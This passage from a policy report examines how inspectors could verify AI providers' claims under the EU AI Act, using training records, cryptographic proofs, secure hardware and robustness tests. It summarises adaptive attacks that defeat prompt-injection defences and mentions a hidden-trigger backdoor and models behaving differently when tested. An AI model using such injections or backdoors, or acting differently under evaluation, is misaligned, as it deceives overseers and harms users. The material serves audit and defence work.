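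The inspector has an advantage because the provider must submit its hashes before it knows which segments she will choose or which tests she will use. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which doesn't disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Even an imperfect set of tests might deter a provider that doesn't know which ones it has to pass.

### Checking while the training runs

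Two systems from 2026 do some of the checking during training, so fewer checkpoints need to be stored. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying research, the trainer hashes all the checkpoints at the end of each pass through the data and records the result on a public ledger. A random number generated afterwards determines which segments to keep, and the trainer deletes the rest. Developers of large language models often go through most of their data only once, so they would have to do this at shorter intervals to save much storage.

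Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, go further by checking individual training steps. Their software takes a fingerprint of the weights at every step and adds it to a signed chain of records. It picks about 1% of the steps at random and immediately repeats them on the trainer's own chips. Because each step can be checked separately, undeclared data are much harder to hide. If the language model's provider trained on 16 million tokens per step, 15 billion undeclared tokens would take up about 940 steps, and the chance that none of them would be checked is less than one in 10,000. But the 3,000 pirated novels would take up only 19 steps, and the chance that none of those would be checked is about 83%.

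The largest model in any of these experiments is one of Liu and Sharma's, with 2.02 billion parameters. Over a short stretch of training on two chips, their system increased this model's training time by up to 19%. They ran their weight-tampering tests on a model with 100 million parameters. All the models in these experiments are at least 35 times smaller than the one in the example file.

The system also depends on a small program that runs on the trainer's own computer and signs the records. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour. That may be good enough for the research leaderboard they built, but a company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover has a stronger motive to attempt forgery and more engineers to work on it. Cryptographic proofs or secure hardware might provide a stronger guarantee.

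### Do providers have to keep a training record?

None of these methods work if the provider hasn't kept the record, and the Act doesn't explicitly require it to. Neither Annex IV nor Annex XI lists checkpoints, random seeds or the order of the data. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but those logs are for monitoring the system in use. The Code of Practice's ten-year rule covers only the completed form, not the material behind it.

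The AI Office could ask for a training record under Article 91, but a provider can't supply a record it has deleted, and the Office's power to order a company to keep its data doesn't extend to general-purpose models as such. For models released before August 2025, the record may no longer exist.

Keeping the training record would not be very expensive. Developers already save checkpoints. Resuming training exactly from a checkpoint requires it to include the running averages that the training program uses to calculate its updates. At about 12 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 840 gigabytes. A thousand of them would fit on 28 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, and the 60 terabytes of training text would need two more. The only changes Choi and colleagues' protocol makes to training are using seeds to set the starting weights and data order, and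 storing those seeds.

The timing of a training record matters more than its storage. If a provider compiles its record only after the AI Office asks for it, it has time to forge one. If it deposits hashes of its data before training and of each checkpoint during training, it has to decide what to falsify before it knows how anyone will check. Shavit suggests that responsible companies start publishing such hashes voluntarily. The Commission could also make the record compulsory for future models, since Article 53(6) allows it to amend Annex XI as technology develops.

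## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove how a model was trained?

Re-running a training record takes a lot of computing power and requires someone other than the provider to handle the provider's data. Cryptography and secure hardware could in principle avoid both problems by letting the provider produce evidence that it couldn't fake and that an inspector could check in seconds without seeing the data. The inspector would have to trust the mathematics behind a cryptographic proof, or the chip's manufacturer if the evidence came from secure hardware.

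### Commitments

Both methods start with a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes a dataset or model at a certain date without revealing it. A hash of the whole dataset is the simplest kind, but an inspector needs the whole dataset to check it. Another kind, the Merkle tree, lets the provider reveal one record at a time. For the CV tool's 40,000 applications, it works like this:

1. The provider adds a secret random number to each application, so that nobody can guess its contents and test the guess. It then computes a hash of each one.
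2. It joins the hashes in pairs, computes a hash of each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left.
3. It deposits this last hash, called the root, with the authority before training starts.

If the authority asks about one application, the provider hands it over with 16 hashes from the tree. The authority can then recalculate the root, and the result will match only if the application was there from the start. The language model's 15 trillion tokens, cut into 7.5 billion passages, would need 33 hashes per passage, or about a kilobyte.

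Without commitments, a company could train on one dataset and give an auditor another. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) uses commitments to prevent this, with a cryptographic receipt that links each model to its training data. A deposited root alone doesn't create that link, because a provider could commit to licensed books and then train on pirated ones.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

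A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, and the provider wants to convince her that the colours differ. She puts the balls behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks whether she swapped them. A provider that can see the colours will always be right, while one that is bluffing has to guess and has less than a one in a million chance of getting 20 answers right in a row. After 20 correct answers, she can be confident that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

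Proofs about long calculations also rely on random questions, but these work much better than re-running random segments of a training record, which can easily miss a single false one. Two straight lines illustrate why. If they are different, they cross at most once, so an inspector who compares their heights at one of a billion positions, chosen at random, has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of mistaking them for the same line. Proof systems turn a calculation into curves with a similar property, so one wrong number gives a curve that differs from the correct one almost everywhere.

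Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* how this works for neural networks, which mostly multiply and add. A procedure called sumcheck checks a sum of a billion terms in about 30 short rounds of questions and answers. For functions that are awkward to express as sums, the provider proves that every input-output pair it used is in a table of permitted pairs. Commitments prevent the provider from changing its numbers between questions.

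### One proof of training, step by step

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, combine these tools into a proof of fine-tuning. If the CV tool's provider used their method, it would go through five stages:

1. **Commit.** The provider builds a tree from the applications. Each entry also covers the application's label, source and licence, and the code that cleaned it. The provider deposits the root with hashes of the untuned model and the training settings.
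2. **Sample.** A public random seed determines which applications go into each training step, so the inspector can work out the selection herself. The provider can also keep the selection secret and prove that every application came from the tree.
3. **Prove each update.** For each step, the provider proves that it calculated the change to the weights from those applications and followed the declared settings. The proof contains a hash of the weights before the step and another of the weights after it.
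4. **Fold.** The provider combines two proofs into one proof that both were valid, then combines the results in the same way. With 64 applications per step, one pass through the data takes 625 steps, and ten rounds of folding reduce these to a single certificate.
5. **Verify.** The inspector checks the certificate against the deposited hashes and the hash of the finished model.

The hashes before and after each step form a chain, so the provider can't leave out or add a step. Akgül and colleagues report a final certificate of about 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

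To save work, they use LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two narrow tables of numbers beside them. For a block of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, two tables of width 8 together contain 131,072 numbers instead of 67 million. The model also has to calculate with rounded numbers that suit the proof. In their tests, this raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2% to 3%.

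*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that also proves the whole training process. Kaizen handled an image model with 10 million parameters. The proof's size and the time needed to check it don't grow with the length of training, but the provider still has to do the proving work for every step.

### Proofs about the finished model

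*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids that work by having the provider prove the finished model's score on some test texts, for example how well it predicts them. The provider commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so it can't tune the model to the test.

This proof doesn't cover the training data, although Liang and colleagues call it a proof of training. Two models trained on different books could get the same score, and both proofs would be valid. The method certifies a result that the provider attributes to its training, but doesn't show how the provider achieved it.

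It could still be useful for claim 2, on licensed books. The AI Office could choose passages from an unlicensed novel and have the provider prove how well the model predicts them, without handing over the weights. But this would be a membership inference test, and although the proof would guarantee that the score was computed correctly, it wouldn't make a false positive any less likely.

### What the proofs cost

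| System | What it proves | Model size (parameters) | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | All of training | 10 million | 15 to 22 minutes per step | 1.4 to 1.6 MB | About 0.1 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | All of fine-tuning | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step | 4 to 6 MB | Under 0.2 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes | Not reported | 2 to 4 seconds |
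| zkLLMPoT | A score of the finished model | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | 17 to 20 MB | Under 0.5 seconds |

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that proving a full training run step by step would take 118,671 hours, or about 13 and a half years, even for Kaizen's small model.

The figures from Akgül and colleagues look surprisingly low. Their system needs at most half a second per example if each proof covers a full batch of 64. *VeriLoRA* (2025) needs at least two minutes per example, and its figures come with model sizes, so they are the safer basis for an estimate.

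The times for zkLLMPoT are sums of separate measurements of operations run on made-up numbers, not timings of a complete proof. If the times kept growing at the same rate with model size, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about five minutes per 512-token test text, after two to three hours to commit to its weights.

Proving how the provider trained the model is far more expensive. Xia and colleagues put the published VeriLoRA times at about 1,000 times those of ordinary fine-tuning. When they measured the system themselves on a 7-billion-parameter model, they got 5,000 to 11,000 times. Suppose the slowdown for the example file is between 1,000 and 10,000:

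- **The CV tool.** The 12 chip-hours for one pass through the applications would become 12,000 to 120,000. On 32 chips that is between two weeks and five months.
- **The language model.** The 45 days of training would become 120 to 1,200 years on the same cluster.

Both estimates assume that the proof systems would work at this size, although the largest model they have been used on has 13 billion parameters. The second also optimistically assumes that full training is no harder to prove than LoRA. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that a proof takes about 500,000 times as much computation as training, which would mean more than 60,000 years.

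Proofs are getting faster to generate, at least for showing that a model produced a certain answer. Xia and colleagues list a 2024 system that needed about 0.39 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model. The company Attestable now reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single chip. If proofs of training could reach that speed, adjusted for the larger model being trained, the cluster would need about 15 years to prove training on 15 trillion tokens, assuming that training takes three times as much work per token.

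Faster chips won't necessarily solve the problem soon. One design that Xia and colleagues reviewed made sumcheck, one part of producing a proof, eight times as fast, but the complete proof became at most 1.64 times as fast because the other parts then limited the speed. Only three of the 20 hardware designs in their review had been tried on a neural network.

Most existing proofs also cover a slightly different calculation from the one the chips perform. Chips train with floating-point numbers and round at every step, while the proof systems use exact whole numbers. To get a valid certificate, the provider would have to train and sell the version the proof describes. The proofs hide the data and the weights but usually reveal the training method, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes is often a trade secret.

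### Commit first, prove later

A provider could commit to its intermediate results during training and prove only the steps an auditor picks afterwards. Xia and colleagues list this approach among the field's open problems. They mention one system that adds 11% to 36% to training time and re-runs the chosen parts on secure hardware instead of proving them. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples. At that rate, the CV tool's 40,000 applications would need up to 6 terabytes of storage, which is affordable.

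Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a plan for training runs as large as the language model's. The provider deposits hashes of its data, starting weights and model design. During training, its chips hash selected intermediate results at every step, and a separate device records hashes of the messages between machines. When the auditor picks a step, the provider repeats it and proves that the hashed data and weights produce the hashed results and messages. The proof would cover the actual floating-point calculation and keep the model's design secret.

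They estimate that this would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a deployable prototype could be ready in about three years. Nobody has built it yet, and they list 13 open problems. The plan doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

Proving only some steps also makes small additions to the training data easy to miss. An auditor who challenged 1,000 of the language model's roughly 940,000 steps at random would have about a 2% chance of picking one of the 19 that included the 3,000 pirated novels. Proving every step would catch all 19 but would take centuries.

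### Secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, where a program can run without the computer's owner being able to read or change it. In a process called attestation, the chip can then sign a statement about what happened inside. Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast, and it avoids the thousandfold slowdown of a cryptographic proof.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, uses attestation to show that a funding agency assessed an application with the model and the rules it had announced. The same structure would suit the CV tool:

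1. The chip loads the training program into the sealed area and computes a hash of it.
2. The program computes hashes of the 40,000 applications and the untuned model, trains on the applications, and computes a hash of the new weights.
3. The chip signs a statement containing all these hashes and a random number from the inspector. It uses a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The inspector checks the signature, the random number, and whether the program's hash matches the version she has read.

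The inspector has to read the training program because the chip would sign the output even of a program that misreports the training. The program could also count the applications from women in the training data and include the total in the signed statement, so the inspector wouldn't need to see any CVs.

Researchers have already applied this idea to safety tests. In an attestable audit, as Bicakci describes it, the test runs inside the sealed area, so outsiders can check which test was run on which model, and that nobody altered the result, without having to trust the organisation that ran it. But an attestable audit examines a finished model, so, like zkLLMPoT, it can't show which data the provider used.

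### What the inspector has to trust

The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. The manufacturer could make a mistake, lose control of its keys or help a large customer to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists successful attacks on SGX, an Intel technology of this kind, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt. An attacker who obtains a chip's signing key can sign a statement about a training run that never took place.

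Physical access is a particular problem. Cloud companies mostly use secure hardware to reassure customers that their staff can't read the customers' data. A model provider would use it to reassure a regulator about itself, and may have the chips in its own building for years. The provider, or specialists it hires, could measure the chips' power consumption or tamper with their voltage. Ansari thinks today's commercial attestation falls substantially short of a version that could withstand a government with physical access, but that the gap is narrowing. He argues for hardware that reveals tampering, since no hardware can be completely tamper-proof.

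Scale is another obstacle. According to Ansari, the secure mode on current AI chips doesn't yet cover jobs spread over several chips, and the language model needed 4,096. Even the CV tool's model, with 140 gigabytes of weights, is too large for the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, so the provider would have to compress it first.

### Devices that log training

Other proposals would add a device that records the chip's work. The most ambitious, called FlexHEG, puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. This processor monitors the instructions and data going in and out, counts the operations and records hashes of the training data. If someone breaks the seal, it erases its secret keys and can permanently disable itself.

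Such a device could help with negative claims. If the devices account for every operation on every chip, and all of those operations belong to the declared training run, the provider had no computing time left for anything else. That would be very good evidence for claim 1, because training on another 15 trillion tokens would double the chip-hours. It would be less useful for claim 2, because training on 3,000 pirated novels takes about 89 chip-hours, or 78 seconds on the whole cluster, which could go unnoticed among restarts and failed steps. The authorities would also need to know about all the provider's chips, since the provider could do the undeclared training on chips without the device.

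No such device is close to regular use. Ansari classes FlexHEG as technically plausible but without a working prototype. He cites an estimate that on-chip metering more generally would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough chips. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware may be able to alter them.

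A recording device on the network could be ready sooner because it doesn't require a new chip. It copies or hashes the messages between machines, as in the plan by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on such devices. It proposes checking random samples of the recorded evidence on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature. The devices can't record messages between chips inside the same machine. But if an inspector repeats a training step and gets different messages from the recorded ones, she knows something in the provider's account is wrong, even if the undeclared data was only a few novels.

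### Files are not the same as facts

If all of this worked, and the language model's provider had a valid certificate for every training step, that would settle whether the provider used any data that it didn't show the inspector, which is one of the hardest questions about a negative claim. If the model's starting weights were generated from a public seed, nothing outside the committed files could have affected the model.

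But the certificate wouldn't show what the files were. Tan and colleagues state that their method assumes an authentic dataset and that they don't consider attacks in which the provider forges one. They say earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption. This is a reasonable starting point for a cryptographer, but for the AI Office the origin of the files is often what is in dispute.

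The second claim is that the provider used only licensed books. In the method by Akgül and colleagues, each entry in the tree includes a licence label, and the proof can show that every label was on the permitted list. But the provider writes the labels. If it marks a pirated novel as "licensed", the proof is still valid even though the claim is false. It could also file the novel under "web pages", where nobody checks for book licences.

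Publishers could close part of this gap by digitally signing each file they license. The proof could then require a valid signature for every book, which the provider couldn't forge without the publisher's secret key. The signature would show who supplied the text, but not that the supplier owned the rights. Pirated novels labelled as web pages would still get through, so the AI Office would also need to search the committed files. An attested program could do this without revealing their contents. It would find exact copies easily, but reworded or fragmented ones much less reliably.

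**Claim 3: no opted-out websites.** A provider can commit to a million web pages and label each one "no opt-out", but the commitment doesn't show that the labels are true. To check them, the inspector needs to know what each website's robots.txt file contained on the day of the crawl. A crawler running on secure hardware could fetch the file together with the page and sign both with the date. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a weather report to explain what this kind of evidence can establish. A trusted computer can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

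Signed pages would therefore be good evidence that the crawler had followed the rules. They wouldn't reveal opted-out articles copied onto other sites, and they wouldn't help with pages that the provider collected years ago or took from an archive whose crawler didn't sign pages.

**Claim 5: 40,000 applications, 48% from women.** The number of applications is the easiest part of any of these claims to prove, because the tree has 40,000 entries and the certificate shows that the provider tuned the model on those entries and no others. The percentage also looks easy, because Akgül and colleagues can prove an upper limit for each group. If every application is marked as coming from a man or a woman, a limit of 20,800 from men guarantees at least 19,200 from women, or 48%.

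But the proof only counts marks in a file. If the true share is 38%, the provider can change the mark on 4,000 applications before it commits to them, and the proof will confirm 48%. The provider could also use a language model to generate 4,000 fake applications from women. Employers could make this harder by signing each batch of applications before they sell it, because the provider would then need their help to change one. Even if the marks were accurate, the certificate couldn't show whether the recruiters' decisions were fair, and it would cover only the tuning.

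In each case, someone else has to provide the extra evidence when the data is transferred. Cryptography can protect a publisher's or employer's signature throughout training, but it can't supply a missing one.

### Do EU rules recognise these proofs?

The AI Act's lists of required documentation, Annexes IV and XI, don't mention zero-knowledge proofs or attestation of training. The nearest equivalent is the secure hash that a provider can enter in the Code of Practice's form, which commits the provider to the finished weights but doesn't prove how it produced them. The research paper *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* suggests that proofs of training could be relevant to the AI Act.

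Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, like the US and the UK, relied on the computing figures developers report and had no independent technical way to verify them. A provider could still submit a proof voluntarily, and the AI Office could decide how much weight to give it. For the CV tool, a proof would create a presumption of compliance only if a harmonised standard covered such proofs, but EN 18286 is about quality management.

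The Commission could use its existing powers under Article 53 to require model developers to make a dated commitment to their training data. This would take very little work compared with a full proof of training, which would be pointless to require while it takes centuries to produce. Without such a commitment, even a perfect proof system in 2030 would have nothing from 2026 to check against.

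## Can claims about robustness be checked independently?

The CV tool's provider claims that rewording a CV changes the tool's decision in under 1% of cases. This claim is about how the tool behaves now, so an inspector can test it herself without a training record or a cryptographic proof. She can open an account, submit original and reworded versions of some CVs, and count how often the decision changes.

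The provider's signed test report is still useful, because she can see from it which test to repeat. But she has to decide how to reword the CVs and how many changed decisions are too many. She also has to make sure she is testing the same tool employers use.

### What Articles 15 and 55 require

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise when people use the system. A hiring tool that rejects a good candidate over a typo isn't robust. Cybersecurity includes resisting attempts to manipulate the system, such as an applicant writing "recommend this candidate" in white letters on a white background. The provider must also state the system's accuracy,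 and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

Article 15 sets no minimum level of robustness and names no metric. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that this lets the provider choose the metric, and warn of "robustness hacking". Suppose the CV tool gives each applicant a score and invites everyone above 70. Rewording the CVs might change 0.8% of the decisions but move 40% of the applicants up or down the ranking. A provider would rather report the 0.8%, even though an employer who reads only the top ten CVs needs to know about the 40%.

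*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the article into seven checks, including stress tests, attacks by a "red team", and monitoring for drift, meaning changes over time in the data the system receives. Several of the checks only establish whether the provider has done some testing, and none sets a result the system must reach.

Anyone who wants a pass or a fail therefore has to supply a number, as Paul and Nandy (2026) observe in *Governance-as-Code*. They propose that providers declare the number openly and justify it. In Claim 6, the provider at least declares a number, so an authority can hold it to 1%, whether or not that figure is "appropriate".

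Article 55 applies to models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing as part of the evaluation, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Nolte and colleagues find no explicit robustness duty for general-purpose models. If claim 1 is true, the language model in the example file is below the systemic-risk threshold, so Article 55 doesn't apply to it.

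### Three hundred reworded CVs

The inspector takes 300 CVs at random from the kind that employers receive. She rewords each one without changing the facts, submits both versions, and counts the pairs in which the decisions differ. Suppose there are none. If rewording changed 1% of decisions, the chance of getting 300 unchanged pairs would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. She can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. When no decision changes, the general formula is:

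upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1 / number of pairs)

A single changed decision is enough to push the bound above 1%:

| Changed decisions in 300 pairs | 95% upper bound | Claim 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | Just confirmed |
| 1 | 1.6% | Undecided |
| 3 | 2.6% | Undecided |
| 7 | 4.3% | Refuted |

Three changes in 300 pairs is a rate of 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.6%. If she finds seven changes, she can reject the claim, because a tool with a true rate of 1% would produce seven or more only about 3% of the time.

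An honest provider can easily fail a test this small. If the true rate is 0.5%, the tool has only a 22% chance of completing 300 pairs without a change. With 3,000 pairs, the inspector could accept up to 20 changes and still be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and the same tool would pass about 92% of the time. That takes 6,000 submissions, which a short script can handle.

She should also submit some CVs twice without rewording them. Paul and Nandy note that language models can give different answers to the same input, because they choose their words partly at random. If 0.7% of decisions change between two identical submissions, rewording didn't cause those changes, though the inconsistency may still worry applicants.

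For a measurement like this, more queries improve accuracy more than deeper access does. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, built 1,650 small classifiers that treated two groups differently. They then trained neural networks to estimate the gap between the groups' average results, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the number of queries from 4 to as many as 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the estimating networks were reasonably large. Adding information about the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The classifiers had just five inputs, so the exact figures won't carry over to a CV tool. But the same reasoning should apply, since a rate of decisions is a property of the outputs, which a customer can already see.

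If 27 national authorities want to check the same tool, they don't each have to repeat the full evaluation. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes one arrangement in which the parties publicly choose a large sample and the provider runs its model on all of it. Each later auditor verifies the claimed result by running the model on a small part of the sample. To detect an error of size g, the sample must grow in proportion to 1/g², but each auditor's part only in proportion to 1/g. For an error of one percentage point, that is on the order of 10,000 evaluations for the provider and 100 for each auditor, ignoring constant factors.

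### The rewordings nobody tried

The 1% bound applies only to CVs and rewordings like the ones the inspector sampled. Suppose she had a language model swap words for synonyms, so that "managed a team" became "led a team". Her 300 clean pairs are not evidence of how the system handles a CV that lists the jobs in a different order, or one by an applicant who writes English as a third language. If such changes reverse one decision in ten, she would not find out by testing more synonyms.

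The pairs also have to be independent. If she writes 30 versions of each of ten CVs, she has 300 pairs but may learn little more than she would from ten. In the worst case, the upper bound is 26%.

Even a true claim can hide a problem. Most CVs are clearly good enough or clearly not, and no synonym will change the decision. Say 5% are borderline, and rewording reverses the decision for 15% of those. The overall rate is then 0.75%, and claim 6 is true, but a borderline applicant has about a one in seven chance that a different choice of words would have changed the outcome. (A tool that rejected everybody would score a perfect 0%, which is one reason to check accuracy as well.)

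### Attackers who adapt

Random rewording is a reasonable model of ordinary applicants, who aren't trying to find the tool's weak spots. The inspector needs a different kind of evidence for people who are.

| Evidence | What the tester does | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Runs the system on a fixed set of examples | Failures are rare on similar examples |
| Adaptive attack | Searches for inputs that cause failures, adjusting to the system's defences | This attacker found nothing with this budget |
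| Certificate | Calculates which changes can't alter a decision | No attacker can succeed within those limits |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much the first two can differ. The researchers tested 12 published defences for language models. Some aim to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers, and others aim to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads for someone else, like the white letters in the CV. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

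The researchers' attacks repeat a cycle in which a program proposes inputs, scores how close each one came to succeeding, and uses the best to propose new ones. They used several optimisation methods for this and also held a contest for more than 500 human attackers. The attacks broke most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time, and none of the defences was robust.

One defence, Spotlighting, puts special markers around trusted text and instructs the model to pay more attention to it. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Attacks from a benchmark's fixed set had a success rate as low as 1%, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious task as a prerequisite for the user's request, so repeating the request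 didn't help.

A provider could therefore truthfully report in its file that 1% of attacks succeeded, and have the logs to prove it, while selling a tool that a determined attacker can nearly always manipulate. An inspector who repeated the provider's test would also get 1%. That would verify the measurement, but she would have to attack the tool herself to find out how secure it is.

These results may overstate the everyday danger, because Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power and tested whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. A single applicant won't run thousands of experiments on a hiring tool, but someone who sells CV advice to ten thousand applicants might, and all of those applicants could then use the same trick.

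Performance can also fall sharply when nobody is attacking. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using conversations in which the model had been instructed to deceive. The detectors' AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, averaged 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie but only 0.67 on other kinds, such as when a model denied knowing the answer to a question from someone with harmful intentions. A provider that reported only the 0.99 would be giving a true figure, but only for the kind of lie its detector was trained on.

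### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate replaces the search for failures with a proof that there are none within certain limits. Randomised smoothing is a common way to get one. In a version for text, the CV tool hides each word with a probability of 90% and decides based on the words that remain. It repeats this many times, hiding different words each time, and the most frequent decision becomes the final one.

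Suppose that it decides to invite an applicant in 95% of these rounds, and that an attacker then replaces any five words in the CV. The chance that the tool hides all five is 0.9^5, or 59%, and in those rounds it sees exactly what it saw before. The attacker can therefore affect at most 41% of the rounds. Even if every one of them changed from "invite" to "reject", 54% would still be "invite". In general, the decision can't change as long as:

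share of rounds with that decision − (1 − 0.9^(words replaced)) > 50%

The guarantee holds for up to five replaced words, whichever words the attacker picks, even if the attacker uses a method that nobody has invented yet. With six replaced words, the left side falls to 48% and the guarantee no longer holds.

For images, the system adds random noise to the pixels instead of hiding words. The guarantee then covers every change smaller than a certain radius:

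radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the same answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If an attacker spread a change of that size evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, each value would change by about 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

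An inspector with access to the smoothed system can check the certificate herself by running the system on enough random copies to estimate p. But the certificate calculated above covers only five replaced words, and an ordinary rewording of a 500-word CV might replace 50 and also add, remove and reorder some. The tool would also base each decision on about 50 words, which is a poor basis for judging a CV. And the guarantee applies only if the provider sells the smoothed version, which is slower because it makes hundreds of decisions for each applicant instead of one.

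### Why a good result can mislead

A model's score may be inflated because the test was in its training data. Suppose a public benchmark has 1,000 questions, a model can solve 60% of questions of that kind, and it has memorised the answers to 200 of them during training. It will score 68% rather than 60%. The provider may not have intended this, since public benchmarks get copied around the web. The membership tests described earlier would often fail to detect it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that seeing the training data can help auditors avoid this problem. The inspector can also guard against it by writing new CVs for each test and keeping them secret.

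The tested version may also differ from the one on sale. Paul and Nandy give the example of an advisory chatbot that looks up its answers in a collection of documents. Three weeks after the assessment, its provider updates the documents, and the share of answers containing made-up information rises from 4% to 9%. The weights haven't changed, so comparing their hashes wouldn't detect the update.

Paul and Nandy think such an update wouldn't require a new assessment because it isn't a "substantial modification". That is debatable, because the definition in AGORA's copy of the Act covers any change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance, with no mention of weights. An unplanned update that doubled the error rate might well qualify, but the provider would have to measure the error rate again to find out.

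A dishonest provider could recognise the inspector's account and send her answers that the tool didn't produce. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, whose developer sometimes returned the answer to a different input. A detector given only the final answers did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the classifiers' internal values improved detection, and the values closest to the input added information even when the detector already had the later ones. National authorities may use an account under a false identity, which is a simpler solution.

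Some models also recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, so a good test result may not carry over to ordinary use.

### What each kind of access is good for

Casper and colleagues divide access into levels, which for the CV tool would work out roughly as follows:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The tool's answers | Changed decisions, and attacks found by trial and error |
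| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as token probabilities | Decisions that were close to going the other way |
| White-box | Weights, all internal values, and the ability to tune the model | Stronger attacks, hidden abilities, and signs of what the model infers about applicants |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Causes of a bias, and failed tests that the provider didn't report |

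With white-box access, she can calculate which small changes to an input would affect the decision most, instead of trying changes blindly. This helps her look for rare failures. Suppose someone has trained the tool to invite every applicant whose CV contains the word "zephyr". A random sample of 300 CVs will almost certainly not include that word, so the tool will pass. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding such backdoors. White-box methods are more likely to find them but may still miss them.

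They also stress that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The 300-pair test assumes that future CVs and rewordings will resemble the sampled ones.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an audit, because it produces concrete evidence about the system itself. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues argue. An auditor who had every document but no access to the tool would know a lot about how the provider built it, and would still have to take its behaviour on trust. Black-box access is nearly enough to check claim 6, but far from enough to check a claim that the tool has no backdoors.

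More access also brings diminishing returns. In the lie-detection experiment, a detector trained on 100 conversations with access to one internal layer of the model did slightly better, on average, than one trained on 3,000 conversations without that access (an AUC of 0.92 against 0.90). Access to further layers added almost nothing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate more queries in exchange for less access, or the reverse. But on one unfamiliar kind of lie, deeper access made the detectors worse, possibly because they had learned the details of the lies in their training data too well.

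### What outside evaluators get under the Code

The Code of Practice's safety and security chapter gives outside evaluators a regular role. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers whose models pose systemic risk, so neither company in the example file would have to follow it.

A copy of the chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets out what the provider must give evaluators:

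- Adequate access, which can include the model's internal values and a version with as few safety measures as possible
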